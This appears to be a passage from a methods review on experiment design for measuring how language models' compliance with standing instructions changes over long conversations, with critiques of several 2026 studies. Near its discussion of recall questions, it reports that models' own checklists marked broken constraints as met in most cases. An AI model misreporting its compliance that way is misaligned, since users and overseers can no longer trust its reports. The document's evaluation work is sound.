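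Scripted replies can influence a model through their style as well as through how well they follow the instruction. When *OmniAssistBench* (2026), a test of models that handle video and sound, put correct answers into the history, the models quickly adopted the format of those answers, which were usually shorter than their own. Short scripted replies would therefore help a model keep to a sentence limit for reasons unrelated to the instruction. Replies that make no sense can also reveal that the history has been altered. GPT-5.2 once apologised for the unrelated text that Huang and colleagues had put in place of its earlier replies.

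Scripted mistakes can have an effect even when they are implausible, however. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) planted wrong answers in the assistant's earlier replies to multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell even though they chose the answers at random instead of using mistakes the model had made. Across their experiments, performance dropped by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. A script can therefore produce imitation, but the amount may differ from what a model's own mistakes would cause.

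One way to get natural scripted replies is to have the tested model write them. The experimenter runs the filler questions with the constraint restated in every message, keeps the replies that comply, and then deletes the restatements. Running the same questions without the constraint gives a matching set of ordinary replies, most of which will break the constraint if the model rarely follows it without being told to.

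Even if every scripted reply complies, a longer conversation contains more examples of compliance. In VerIFY, such examples kept compliance high without any instruction. To vary only length, an experiment should keep the number of relevant examples fixed. For instance, each conversation could have five replies that keep to the sentence limit, with the rest of the filler made up of exchanges where the constraint does not apply. Such exchanges are difficult to write for a limit on every reply but easy for a rule about prices, which is a good reason to include constraints that apply only to some replies.

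Free replies are still better for estimating how often a model will break a rule in ordinary use. The two approaches also work well in sequence. The experimenter first lets the model generate complete conversations and records its lapses, then replays each conversation twice, once with the original replies and once with the lapses corrected. The user messages stay the same, and the model answers the test request again in both versions. If correcting the lapses restores compliance at turn 50 to its level at turn 1, imitation of the earlier lapses accounts for the decline. If compliance stays low, the decline has another cause, perhaps the length of the conversation or the test request itself.

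## Holding topic and task difficulty constant

Compliance can fall because of the test request itself rather than anything earlier in the conversation. The simplest safeguard is to use the same test requests at every conversation length. If a question about earthquakes follows 40 filler turns in one condition, it should follow 0, 10 and 20 in others, in the same words. Researchers can then compare compliance on the same request across lengths, and longer conversations won't end in harder requests than shorter ones.

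Benchmarks often draw new questions for each length, so task difficulty can change along with length. *Prompt Design at Scale* shows this risk in a separate experiment from the one on rules, in which models recalled facts from 2,000 to 512,000 tokens of invented reference text. With new questions at each length and the text in markdown format, Gemini Flash's accuracy appeared to rise from 90% at 256,000 tokens to 100% at 512,000. There was no such rise when the same 20 questions were used at every length. The weakness of this fixed set is that the distance between fact and question grows with length, because all its facts come from the first 2,000 tokens.

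*ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark of conversations with several constraints, found no effect of length between 4 and 10 user turns. The share of tasks solved rose by 0.53 points per added turn, with a standard error of 0.46, so a drop of more than about two points from 4 to 10 turns is unlikely. But the short and long conversations contain different tasks, and easier tasks in the long ones could hide a decline caused by length.

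The constraint's wording also needs to stay the same. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) compared instructions that ask for the same exact count in different words. Across nine models, a longer version lowered compliance by 6.7 points, and a version that put the target count later lowered it by 18.2 points. Rephrasing the constraint for each arm could therefore produce a difference that large without any change in conversation length.

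### Crossing length with difficulty

Using the same requests in every condition shows whether length matters for those requests, but length might matter more for some than for others. Suppose an experiment has two lengths, 0 and 40 filler turns, and two test requests under the three-sentence limit. The easy request is "What is a pastel de nata?" and the hard one is the earthquake question. The table gives three invented sets of compliance rates, in percent.

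| | Easy, short | Easy, long | Hard, short | Hard, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length has no effect | 95 | 95 | 75 | 75 |
| Length affects both requests equally | 95 | 85 | 75 | 65 |
| Length mostly affects the hard request | 95 | 93 | 75 | 45 |

A natural conversation that starts with easy questions and ends with hard ones would cover only the first and last columns. Compliance would fall by 20, 30 or 50 points, and all three falls would look like compliance decay. In the first row, difficulty causes the whole fall. In the second, difficulty causes 20 points of it and length causes 10. In the third, difficulty alone lowers compliance by 20 points and length alone lowers it by 2, while the other 28 points are lost only when the conversation is long and the request is hard.

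Those 28 points are an *interaction*, which means that the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. To calculate it, subtract the loss on the easy request from the loss on the hard one:

$$(75 - 45) - (95 - 93) = 28$$

The same calculation gives zero for the second row, where length has a pure effect. When there is an interaction, the experimenter should report the effect of length separately for each level of difficulty. In the third row, for example, the average loss is 16 points, which is not accurate for either request.

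Some interactions arise only because the same change in odds produces a smaller percentage-point change when compliance is near 100%. Suppose added length divides the odds of compliance by three for every request. Compliance would fall from 95% to 86% for an easy request and from 75% to 50% for a hard one, losses of 9 and 25 points, even though length affected the odds equally. The interaction in the third row also appears in the odds, which fall by a factor of 1.4 for the easy request and 3.7 for the hard one.

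Both requests also need a low no-instruction baseline, which rules out the currency question as the easy request.

### Making the task harder without adding distance

Task difficulty can lower compliance even when the instruction is only a few words away. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) starts with 90 prompts that each combine a writing task with a constraint a program can check, such as using only capital letters. Some versions of these prompts add a second task to the same message. The study covers three models and more than 8,000 prompts. The last three columns of the table below give compliance rates in percent.

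| Added task | Tokens in prompt | Tokens in reply | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 538 | 86.1 | 89.3 | 88.9 |
| Trivia question | 98 | 558 | 82.2 | 83.0 | 87.8 |
| Multiple-choice question | 166 | 610 | 82.0 | 77.4 | 86.2 |
| One arithmetic problem | 139 | 624 | 83.6 | 78.5 | 81.9 |
| Three arithmetic problems | 282 | 977 | 71.1 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Five arithmetic problems | 393 | 1,150 | 66.7 | 72.2 | 70.4 |
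| Summary of a news article | 892 | 629 | 77.5 | 78.9 | 86.8 |

Mittal summarises the losses as 2 to 21%, while the detailed results range from 1.1 to 19.5 points. The news article added the most text to the prompt but caused smaller losses than five arithmetic problems in all three models, so prompt length can't explain the losses. Reply length is a more plausible cause, because a longer reply has more places to break a rule and ends further from the instruction.

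DeepSeek-V3.1 did better with three problems than with one, so the number of problems is an unreliable measure of difficulty. A safer, more direct measure is the compliance rate for each request in a short conversation where the constraint has just been stated. That rate applies only to the constraint tested. The earthquake question, for example, makes a sentence limit harder to follow but hardly affects compliance with a ban on the word "Paris".

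Constraints on how the reply ends were among the most fragile. With one added arithmetic problem, compliance with a required closing phrase fell by 50 points in DeepSeek-V3.1 and by 17 points in each of the other models, while compliance with bans on words or commas fell little or not at all. Each type of constraint had only six prompts, so the figures for individual types are rough.

Many of these failures may not be due to forgetting. In one prompt, the user asks for a rap song that finishes with "Peace!" and no words after it, then asks for a summary of a news article. The model ended the song with "Peace!" and wrote the summary underneath. The program scored this as a violation, but a reader could reasonably take the rule to cover only the song. Mittal examined 187 failures in which the model had completed the added task correctly. By the study's descriptions of the failure types, in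 169 of them the model followed the constraint in one part of the reply and dropped it in another. Some of those are clear violations, such as using commas in the arithmetic when the instruction was to use none in the response. Still, a hard test request should be one demanding question rather than two joined tasks, and the constraint should explicitly cover the whole reply.

Experimenters should score answers for correctness as well as compliance, since a model can keep to a sentence limit by answering badly. Accuracy on single arithmetic problems fell by 3 to 11 points in the three models Mittal tested when a formatting constraint was added.

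Mittal also crossed the number of constraints with the number of arithmetic problems, and the two factors interacted in opposite directions in two of the models. For o4-mini, adding three problems lowered the share of replies that met every constraint by 3 points when there was one constraint and by 22.5 points when there were five. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the share fell by 15 points with one constraint and did not change with five. Most cells contain about 20 prompts, so either pattern could be due to chance.

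Adding rules can make a task harder even when no second task is added. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 24% with 40 and none with 80. Having more rules to break explains only part of this drop. If the model had followed each rule as reliably as it did with 10, it would have followed every rule in 77% of essays with 40 rules and 60% with 80.

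The mix of rules also changed as the number of rules grew. Every prompt included the same five rules about the essay's structure, which made up half of the smallest set and 3% of the largest. The other rules required or banned particular words. Average success rates per rule at different set sizes therefore reflect different mixes of rules. The five constant rules provide the best evidence, and the paper reports that perfect compliance with them had also collapsed by the time prompts contained 80 rules.

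This experiment doesn't vary context length separately from rule count. Each added rule lengthens the prompt, and no arm pads a short list to the length of a long one. Rule count is the more likely cause, since even 160 short rules make a small prompt for these models, but length could also contribute.

### Filler on the same topic or another

Topic needs the same treatment as difficulty. Forty turns about Lisbon might affect the earthquake question differently from forty turns about baking. But if an experiment compared only those two arms, the result could also reflect other differences between the filler turns, such as shorter replies in the baking turns. Using test requests on both subjects solves this problem.

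| | Request about Lisbon | Request about baking |
|---|---|---|
| Filler about Lisbon | Same topic | Topic changes |
| Filler about baking | Topic changes | Same topic |

Each set of filler turns and each request now appears once with a matching topic and once with a topic change. Comparing the averages of the two diagonals cancels any general difference between the fillers or between the requests, leaving the effect of changing topic. Running every cell of the table with 10 filler turns and again with 40 shows whether that effect grows with length. Same-topic filler needs an extra check for leaks.

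A change of topic may matter more in long conversations. In *Beyond Continuity*, Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026) joined the openings of unrelated conversations so that they knew exactly where the topic changed. (This is a different group from the one that ran the arithmetic experiment in the previous section.) Ten models then labelled each user message as a new topic or a continuation and listed the relevant earlier turns. Most models were worse at detecting a single topic change when the researchers placed it later in the conversation.

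Part of that fall may come from the scoring method, F1, which penalizes both missed topic changes and false alarms. Suppose a model detects 90% of real changes and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary turns. With one real change, F1 would be about 0.86 among 4 ordinary turns and 0.62 among 20, even though both rates stayed the same. If conversations with later changes also had more turns in total, the score would fall even if the model did not get worse at detecting them.

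A model that recognised a new topic also didn't necessarily disregard the old one. On one of the two datasets, GPT-4o-mini spotted topic changes better than any other non-reasoning model, but it still listed earlier turns as relevant every time the topic changed.

A standing constraint should still apply after the topic changes. A user who said "keep every answer to three sentences" still wants short answers after moving from trams to baking. Sinha and colleagues, however, count a model as right only if it treats nothing before a topic change as relevant, and a model that is good at discarding old context might discard the limit as well. Whether this happens is an open question because their experiment did not include standing constraints, but the crossed design above could be used to test it.

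### Single-message versions as a measure of difficulty

Sometimes the request has to differ between arms, such as when the user changes a requirement partway through. The experimenter can then measure how difficult each version is by giving the model the whole version in a single message. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* with 414 programming, database, arithmetic and tool-use tasks. They adapted these from tasks by Laban and colleagues in which the model receives the request piece by piece.

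In one task, a chef buys 4 bags of onions and the model must calculate the cost. One version of the conversation adds two neutral questions about the number of bags, such as why it matters for the result. In two other versions, the user suggests 2 bags instead, then rejects the change in one and accepts it in the other. The table gives average accuracy across eight models, in percent.

| Version of the task | In one message | Over several turns |
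|---|---|---|
| Original task | 91.7 | 55.4 |
| Original task with neutral questions | not tested | 51.0 |
| Change proposed and rejected | 84.2 | 47.4 |
| Change proposed and accepted | 85.1 | 49.9 |
| Changed task stated directly | 90.9 | not tested |

The changed task is hardly more difficult than the original, since scores differ by only 0.9 points when each is stated directly. Difficulty therefore explains little of the 5.6 points that models lost when the user accepted a change during the conversation.

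The single-message versions also help separate the harm from a rejected proposal from the harm caused by extra turns. A rejected proposal lowered scores by 7.5 percentage points in one message and 8.1 over several turns. The proposal and the way the task is delivered therefore barely interact when measured in percentage points, and most of the harm would have occurred without a long conversation.

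Spreading the original task over turns lowered performance by 36.3 points, much more than any other change in the experiment. Like the result of Laban and colleagues, this drop reflects the combined effects of gradual disclosure, more turns, and more of the model's own replies. In a manual check, 98.6% of the user messages meant to reveal part of the task did so properly, so lost information explains little of the drop.

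The neutral questions lowered scores by another 4.4 points without changing the task, which looks like a cleaner effect of length, but the loss was very uneven across tasks. Averaged over the eight models, it was 12 points in programming, 4 in tool use, 2 in arithmetic and zero in database queries. Three models account for most of the loss in programming, including Claude Sonnet 5, which fell from 88% to 58%. An effect of length alone should not be so concentrated in one kind of task. The questions were also about the task itself and often came before the user had supplied all the details, so they may have encouraged the model to commit to an answer early. Two questions about something unrelated would have added the same number of turns without that risk, but the experiment did not include that condition.

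Chen and colleagues then repeated the added exchanges up to four times in four of the smaller models. Eight neutral questions lowered accuracy from 47.6% to 39.5%, while four proposals, each followed by a rejection, lowered it to 26.8%. Both arms added eight user messages, so the further loss of nearly 13 points came from the content of the exchanges. Each repetition in the rejection arm also added a new wrong value, so that arm's decline with length is partly due to more competing text. Across all ten models tested, 60% of the new errors after a single rejected proposal contained the rejected value.

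### Follow-up messages that press against the constraint

Users often ask for more as a conversation goes on, and those requests can push a model towards breaking a constraint. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, separated this pressure from the number of turns. Seven models wrote research proposals from 38 briefs, each with five to eight firm constraints, such as a budget limit. In one arm, the user's follow-up was "Continue." In another, the user asked the model to make the proposal more novel, strengthen the design or add a component. Both arms had six turns and ended with a request for a final proposal. A third arm asked for the proposal in a single message.

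A model judge scored how well each final proposal respected the constraints, from 0 to 4. For the six models that Claude Opus 4.6 judged in all three arms, the average score was 3.75 in the single-message arm, 3.79 after neutral follow-ups and 3.48 after pressing ones. Five extra turns did not measurably lower these models' scores by themselves, and the pressing messages caused the decline.

The results for the seventh model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, show why every arm needs the same judge. The difference between the paper's overall averages for the single-message arm (3.77) and the neutral arm (3.66) doesn't isolate the effect of added turns, because Opus judged Sonnet in the first average and GPT-5.4, a stricter judge, did so in the second. With GPT-5.4 judging all three arms, Sonnet scored 3.05 in a single message, 2.86 after neutral follow-ups and 2.42 after pressing ones. The extra turns may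 therefore have lowered Sonnet's score a little, but the pressure lowered it more.

Kruthof had the judge score every turn for only two models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score dropped by 0.39 at turn 2, when the user first applied pressure, and by only another 0.05 over the next three turns. GPT-5.4's score barely changed under pressure. Neither model had a similar drop with neutral follow-ups. Gemini's pattern fits a reaction to the first pressuring request much better than a gradual effect of length, though it comes from one model and 38 conversations.

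Kruthof points out that "Continue." is not perfectly neutral, because it invites the model to elaborate. The pressing messages pose a different problem because a user who asks for one more component may be willing to go over budget. Vetting the filler for conflicts should keep such requests out of a length experiment. An experiment on pressure should include the same number of these requests at each length, at the same distance from the test request.

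### Recall questions

The twin copy of each conversation, described earlier with *TriggerBench*, ends with a *recall question* about the constraint instead of the test request. Each conversation falls into one of four groups, depending on the replies to the two copies.

| | Reply satisfies the constraint | Reply breaks the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Model states the constraint correctly | Ordinary compliance | The model can find the constraint but did not apply it |
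| Model does not state it correctly | Chance, imitation of earlier replies, or a poor recall question | Consistent with forgetting |

Kruthof asked models to restate the brief after each of the first five turns, in a separate copy of the conversation. The last restatements were 97.3% accurate on average, and all those not cut short by the output limit passed the 80% threshold. Even so, many of the models' final proposals did not fully respect the constraints. Under pressure, the share of proposals that failed despite a correct restatement ranged from 8% for GPT-5.4 to 93% for Llama 3.3 70B, as judged by Opus.

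These shares shouldn't be read as the effect of the conversation. Flash-Lite's share was already 42% at turn 1, before any follow-up, and reached 87% at turn 5. Opus also judged 91% of the failures to be mild, meaning they stretched a constraint without clearly breaking it, although human raters found more outright violations than Opus did.

A correct answer to a recall question shows only that the model can find the constraint when something directs it there. In the softmax formula, an instruction's score depends on what the model is writing at the time. The sentence limit may score high when the model is answering a question about answer length and low when it is answering one about an earthquake. Good recall therefore rules out the constraint having dropped out of the context, but not dilution of attention. Kruthof's conversations were also short, filling at most 6.3% of a model's context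 window, so they provide little evidence about recall after hundreds of turns.

The recall question should be asked in a copy of the conversation, even if it comes after the test request. In the main conversation, a question asked after the request would follow a reply that may have broken the limit, and the model might adjust its answer to fit that reply. A question asked before the request would act as a reminder, and one of Kruthof's arms shows how much that can matter. When the model revisited the brief twice within the main conversation, the share of proposals that failed despite a correct restatement fell from 55% to 36% for Qwen3-235B but barely changed for Llama 3.3 70B. Recall questions in the main conversation would therefore have made some models look more compliant than they are.

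The wording of the question also matters, because "What limit did I set on the length of your answers?" reveals that a limit exists, while "What standing instructions have I given you?" does not. Asking the same question in conversations where the user never set a limit shows how often the model invents one. Refusals need their own category, because scoring them as forgetting would exaggerate how much a model forgets in long conversations. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, models asked about facts missing from the text never invented an answer in 5,760 attempts, but some increasingly declined to answer as the text grew. When questions contained a false statement, Claude Haiku's refusal rate rose from 0% at 2,000 tokens to 90% at 128,000.

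Experimenters need to score the reply itself, because a model's own report of whether it complied can be wrong. Kruthof's final prompt asked for a checklist of the constraints. In five of the models, the judge found 282 cases where a proposal stretched or broke a constraint. The checklist mentioned that constraint in 229 of these cases, marking it as met in 223 and as unmet in none.

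## Adding comparison arms matched for length

Adding text to a conversation changes both how much the model reads and what it reads. An experimenter interested only in length can add bland filler. Measuring the effect of the content itself requires a third arm, matched for length, to separate that effect from the effect of length.

Suppose someone suspects that pasted guidebook pages, written in long flowing paragraphs, make a model break the three-sentence limit in the Lisbon conversation. The plain arm contains the limit, a few short turns and the earthquake question. In the content arm, the user also pastes 6,000 tokens of guidebook pages. In the neutral arm, which is a *length-matched control*, the user pastes 6,000 tokens of tram timetables at the same point. If $p$, $c$ and $n$ are the compliance rates in the plain, content and neutral arms, the total loss splits into two parts:

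$$p - c = (p - n) + (n - c)$$

The first bracket is the loss from volume and the second is the loss from content. The table gives some invented rates, in percent.

| Plain | Neutral | Content | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 89 | 70 | The content of the guidebook pages |
| 90 | 71 | 70 | The volume of text |
| 90 | 80 | 70 | Volume and content, about equally |
| 90 | 60 | 70 | The timetables do harm of their own, or the guidebook pages offset some of the cost of volume |

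Without the neutral arm, every row is just a fall from 90% to 70%.

The split is valid only if the neutral text has no effect beyond that of its volume. Liu recommends that any claim about length be tested with neutral text that the model can attend to, placed at the same positions. The choice of text also matters, because whitespace would make volume look far more harmful on MMLU than ordinary text would, as described earlier.

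### Replacing replies with text of equal length

The 2026 study by Li and colleagues has the same three arms, but it removes content instead of adding it. The original replies have both content and length, the single word "Acknowledged" has neither, and the repeated word has only length. The two replacements raised scores almost equally, by .069 and .068.

The researchers chose ten candidates per combination of model and task for this comparison before seeing any length-matched results. The 95% interval for the length-matched gain runs from .027 to .110, which is good evidence that content matters. The evidence that length does not matter is weaker, because the difference between the two placeholder arms could be anywhere from −.039 to .035, and a drop of .039 would be more than half the size of the gain.

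The matching was also approximate, because Li and colleagues counted words and treated any unbroken string of characters as one word. Such a string can be many tokens long in a program or database query, so in those tasks the repeated placeholder may have had fewer tokens than the reply it replaced. They also point out that the repeated word is unusually regular text, and that the user messages stayed the same even though a real user might have reacted differently to the new replies.

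### Matching the format of the text

Neutral text made by repeating one word looks very different from the original. Huang and colleagues avoided this in their replacement test by using random Wikipedia passages, or random Python code when the suspected problem was code carried over from an earlier reply.

*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (Huang, 2026) matched the format even more closely. It tested "skills", which are pages of reusable guidance placed before a task, such as steps for cleaning data. The neutral arm used a skill about setting up office supplies, with the same wrapper, a similar layout and a length within 1% of the relevant skill's. Across 56 tasks and nine model configurations, the pass rate was 68.3% with no skill, 67.5% with the relevant skill and 66.9% with the office-supply skill.

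The neutral arm, which used the office-supply skill, tests whether useful guidance raised the pass rate while the longer prompt lowered it, so that the two effects cancelled out. The other two arms can't separate these effects. If they did cancel out, the relevant skill should clearly beat the office-supply skill, but it led by only 0.6 points, with an interval from −2.2 to 3.4. A benefit of two or three points could still have gone undetected. Huang calls the office-supply text "a control, not a harmless placebo", because unrelated instructions can also change what a model does.

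Matching arms by number of turns is less precise than matching them by number of tokens. Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026), in *Is Length Really A Liability?*, asked three small models 999 yes-or-no questions, either alone or at the end of conversations of 6 to 21 turns. The earlier turns contained procedural confirmations, material related to the question, invented terms or misleading hints. As the conversation grew, Qwen2.5-7B became more likely to answer correctly after procedural turns and less likely after misleading ones, while Phi-4-mini improved with all four kinds of content. More turns did not generally reduce accuracy. The study did not match token counts, so some of the differences between kinds of content may come from the amount of text.

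### A study of requirements and prohibitions

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, applied the three-arm design directly to compliance. The study reports 4,416 trials with 12 models, though its per-model counts add up to 4,776. In each conversation, the model helps a software team find out why a web application's connections timed out. At turn 2, the user tells it to read a policy file containing eight formatting rules. The user then makes more requests, and after turn 5 just asks the model to continue the investigation. The test request, for a detailed written account of the incident, comes at turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25.

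The design has several strengths. The test request has the same wording at every turn, a program checks each rule, and nearly every combination of model, arm and turn has about 30 trials. The rules include three requirements, such as starting with "STATUS:", and five prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. Gamage also labelled each rule easy, medium or hard, to avoid mistaking differences in difficulty for differences between requirements and prohibitions.

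The paper concludes that compliance decays for prohibitions but not for requirements. Its main example is Mistral Large 3, whose compliance with prohibitions falls from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16 while its compliance with requirements stays at 100%. These figures come from the plain arm, and the only prohibition they cover is the one on bullet points. The next table shows compliance with every rule in the plain arm, in percent, at turns 5 and 25.

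| Rule | Type | Labelled difficulty | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen 3.5 397B | Nemotron 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End with a fixed marker | Requirement | Easy | 100 → 100 | 47 → 33 | 43 → 87 |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | Requirement | Easy | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 57 → 100 |
| Include the incident number | Requirement | Hard | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 37 → 100 |
| Never use "however" | Prohibition | Easy | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 97 |
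| Never use headers | Prohibition | Medium | 100 → 87 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Never use code blocks | Prohibition | Medium | 100 → 53 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 100 |
| Never use the first person | Prohibition | Hard | 100 → 97 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 97 |
| Never use bullet points | Prohibition | Hard | 73 → 20 | 60 → 10 | 77 → 63 |

Gemma 4 31B, the only other model with results for each rule, followed all eight in every plain-arm trial.

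Most of the decay was in compliance with the bullet-point rule. Mistral also used more code blocks over time and, to a lesser extent, more headers, but all three models followed the other prohibitions at least 93% of the time. Compliance with the requirements also varied. Qwen left out the closing marker more often than it broke any prohibition except the one on bullet points, and Nemotron's compliance with all three requirements rose sharply between turns 5 and 25.

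The difficulty labels are not enough to support the general claim. Gamage labels both the incident number and the bullet-point ban as hard, but they were not equally difficult for Mistral, which at turn 5 followed the first in every trial and the second in only 73%. The ban on the first person is also labelled hard, yet compliance with it barely declined. A simpler explanation is that models are very likely to use bullet points when asked for a detailed incident report, but rarely use "I" or "however". The study cannot test this because it has no baseline without the instructions.

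The policy file words the bullet-point rule as "Use numbered lists only; never bullet points," so the rule requires one format as well as prohibiting another. The program counts any line that starts with a dash or an asterisk, including one nested under a numbered item. Some models may have treated a numbered list with nested bullets as following the rule.

The p-value below $10^{-33}$ reported with Mistral's decline comes from a test of whether prohibitions fail more often than requirements overall, which could be true even if compliance with neither declined. The test of whether the gap widens with more turns gives p = 0.040 for Mistral. It gives a much smaller value for Nemotron, but the table suggests that much of that widening came from better compliance with requirements.

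None of this casts doubt on the bullet-point decline in Mistral and Qwen, but the plain arm can't show what causes it, because turns, tokens, instruction distance and the model's own replies all increase together. The test request may also get harder even though its wording is fixed, since a longer investigation leaves more to write up.

### What the tool descriptions added

In the content arm, Gamage added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in total. Each description lists what the tool does and what inputs it takes. In the neutral arm, the 20 added tools were monitoring probes with a similar structure.

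The neutral arm ran on only two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. For these models the results record only whether a reply broke any of the eight rules, so they don't separate prohibitions from the other rules. Averaged over the six test turns, Gemini broke at least one rule in 33% of plain trials and 46% of trials with cloud tools. Llama's rates were 19% and 27%. The paper attributes 62% of Gemini's increase to the content of the cloud tools and 38% to the volume of text. It attributes all of Llama's increase to the content.

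These shares are much less certain than they look. With about 180 trials per arm, the 95% interval for Llama's 7-point increase runs from roughly −1 to 16 if the trials are independent, so there may have been no increase to divide. Gemini's total increase is clearer, but the interval for the part attributed to content, about 8 points, runs from roughly −2 to 18. The increases are also likely to be overestimates, because Gamage chose these two models for having the largest and most consistent increases among those tested at that stage.

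The neutral descriptions were longer, averaging 620 tokens against 482, which adds nearly 2,800 tokens over 20 tools. This mismatch strengthens the paper's conclusion, since the neutral arm did less harm despite containing more text. A bigger worry is that monitoring probes may not be neutral in a conversation about a failing application. They are plausible tools for the job, and a tool description gives the model an available action as well as more text.

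The neutral arm is missing for Qwen and Nemotron, where it would help most. Adding cloud tools at turn 5 cut Qwen's compliance with the bullet-point rule from 60% to 10%, by far the largest effect of the tools on any rule in Qwen. Nemotron's rate of breaking at least one rule rose by 20 points on average, more than Gemini's or Llama's. Either effect could come from the volume of the added material or from its content, and Gamage acknowledges that the study does not separate the two in these models.

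Mistral shows a different pattern. At turn 5, the tools lowered its compliance with the bullet-point rule from 73% to 50%, and with the "STATUS:" requirement from 100% to 73%, so compliance fell slightly more for the requirement than for the prohibition. From turn 10 onward, Mistral often broke the bullet-point rule even without the tools, and the ten thousand extra tokens made no visible difference, with average compliance at 34% in the plain arm and 37% with the tools.

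### Where the tool descriptions go

Gamage attributes the harm to the added tools pushing the policy file further from the point where the model is writing. Whether they do depends on where the software puts them. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Define tools*, its interface builds a system prompt from the tool definitions and any system prompt the developer supplies. For Claude models, the tools therefore come before the whole conversation, including the policy file at turn 2. They increase conversation length and move the rules further from the start, but they don't change the distance between the rules and the test request.

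The tool definitions also don't accumulate across turns. Gamage kept the tools available for nine turns in most trials, but the interface rebuilds the prompt for each call, so each prompt contains only one copy of the tool list.

For some older Mistral models, the source code of kani, a library for working with language models, puts the tool list just before the last user message. There the same 10,000 tokens would fall between the policy file and the test request, adding distance as well as length. Mistral Large 3 may or may not use that layout. An experimenter who adds tools should therefore inspect the assembled prompt for each model, because the same arm can test length alone in one model and length and distance together in another.

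Gamage describes the rules in the policy file as system-prompt instructions, but the model reads them by opening the file with a tool. Tool outputs rank below user messages in the hierarchy described earlier. Some failures may therefore reflect the file's low authority, although the user does tell the model to acknowledge the rules.

### Recomputing the turn threshold

The paper condenses its results into a "safe turn depth", the turn at which compliance with a rule falls to 50%. It defines this for the arm with cloud tools and estimates it by drawing a straight line between neighbouring test turns. If compliance is $C_1$ at turn $t_1$ and falls below 50% to $C_2$ at turn $t_2$, the threshold is

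$$t_1 + \frac{C_1 - 0.5}{C_1 - C_2}\,(t_2 - t_1)$$

In the plain arm, Qwen followed the bullet-point rule in 18 of 30 trials at turn 5 and 11 of 30 at turn 10. Interpolating between these gives a 50% threshold of $5 + (0.600 - 0.500)/(0.600 - 0.367) \times 5$, or 7.1 turns, which matches the paper's figure. With the cloud tools, Qwen's compliance was 10% at turn 5 and never rose above 13%, so it never crossed 50%. The reported threshold therefore comes from the plain arm, although the definition refers to a different arm.

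| Model | Reported threshold | Recomputed with cloud tools | Recomputed in the plain arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 7.1 | Below 50% at every tested turn | 7.1 |
| Nemotron 120B | Above 25 | Below 50% at every tested turn | 9.0, with a later recovery |

Nemotron's entry is the most misleading. A threshold above 25 should mean that compliance never fell below 50%, but Nemotron's compliance with the cloud tools never reached 50%. Even the correctly calculated thresholds are imprecise. Mistral's interval runs from 5.0 to 16.7 turns, and its lower end is the earliest turn tested.

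The word "safe" is also too strong for a point where the model breaks the rule half the time. The paper recommends restating the rules before the threshold, at intervals of up to seven turns for Qwen and ten for Mistral, and states in its abstract that this restores compliance. None of the three arms included restating the rules, so this claim is an untested prediction.

### Turns against tokens

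Gamage also ran a regression to see whether turns or tokens better predicted a broken rule. Tokens were a strong predictor (p = $3.4 \times 10^{-8}$), while turns added almost nothing (p = 0.78). Gamage concludes that the limit is a number of tokens rather than turns, and converts Mistral's threshold to about 15,000 tokens.

Mistral's compliance with the bullet-point rule crosses 50% at 10.6 turns in both arms, although the arm with cloud tools contains about 10,000 more tokens. This contradicts the idea that a fixed token budget sets the limit, since compliance in that arm should then have crossed 50% much earlier.

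The regression probably found an effect of tokens for other reasons. The cloud tools add about 10,000 tokens to every conversation that has them, so the token count partly reflects which arm a trial belongs to, and any harm from the tools' content would look like an effect of tokens. Token counts also depend on how much each model writes, and a long report has more places to break a rule than a short one. GPT-4o-mini broke at least one rule in every trial and Gemma almost never broke any, so their results had little room to change. Running the regression separately within each model and arm would be more informative, although turns and tokens rise together too closely in the plain arm to separate their effects.

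Gamage is frank about several limits:

- All eight rules concern formatting, so the rates may not apply to rules about what information a model may disclose.
- The model writes its own replies, so lapses can build up through imitation, and visible compliance with the requirements may help to sustain them.
- Different trials cover different test turns, so the curves do not follow individual conversations.
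- The analysis does not adjust for the length of the reply.
- The commercial interfaces do not reveal attention, so the paper's explanation, that the policy file loses attention as text accumulates, remains a hypothesis.

The paper suggests repeating the late tests with a perfect earlier history, much as VerIFY does with its scripted compliant replies. Only the user's messages are identical in the plain and cloud-tool arms, not the whole histories as the paper says. Identical histories would protect the comparison between the arms from accumulated lapses. But in the cloud-tool arm, the model writes its replies with the extra tools already available, so any early effect of the tools can carry forward through those replies.

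### A checklist for matching arms

1. Match tokens, not just the number of items. *Chain on Demand* (2026), which studies how chatbots retrieve old conversation turns, first added random turns until the number of entries was about equal, then ran a separate control that matched the amount of text in tokens.

2. Match positions as well as totals. *RoutePrism* (2026), on how the order in which an agent's memory is built affects its answers, first made paired prompts equal in tokens. It then used shared text before and after the memory so that the question also started at the same point. The difference between the arms remained.

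3. Match the role and format. If the content arm adds a user message with headings and lists, the neutral arm should too. Tool descriptions need other tool descriptions as their control, and the model should have no more reason to use the tools in one arm than in the other.

4. Use several versions of the neutral text. *RoutePrism* tried two forms of padding, and *Chain on Demand* drew its random turns five times and averaged the results.

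5. Run all three arms on every model and at every length that the conclusion covers. Score each constraint separately in all of them. A neutral arm that records only "any rule broken" cannot support a claim about one type of rule.

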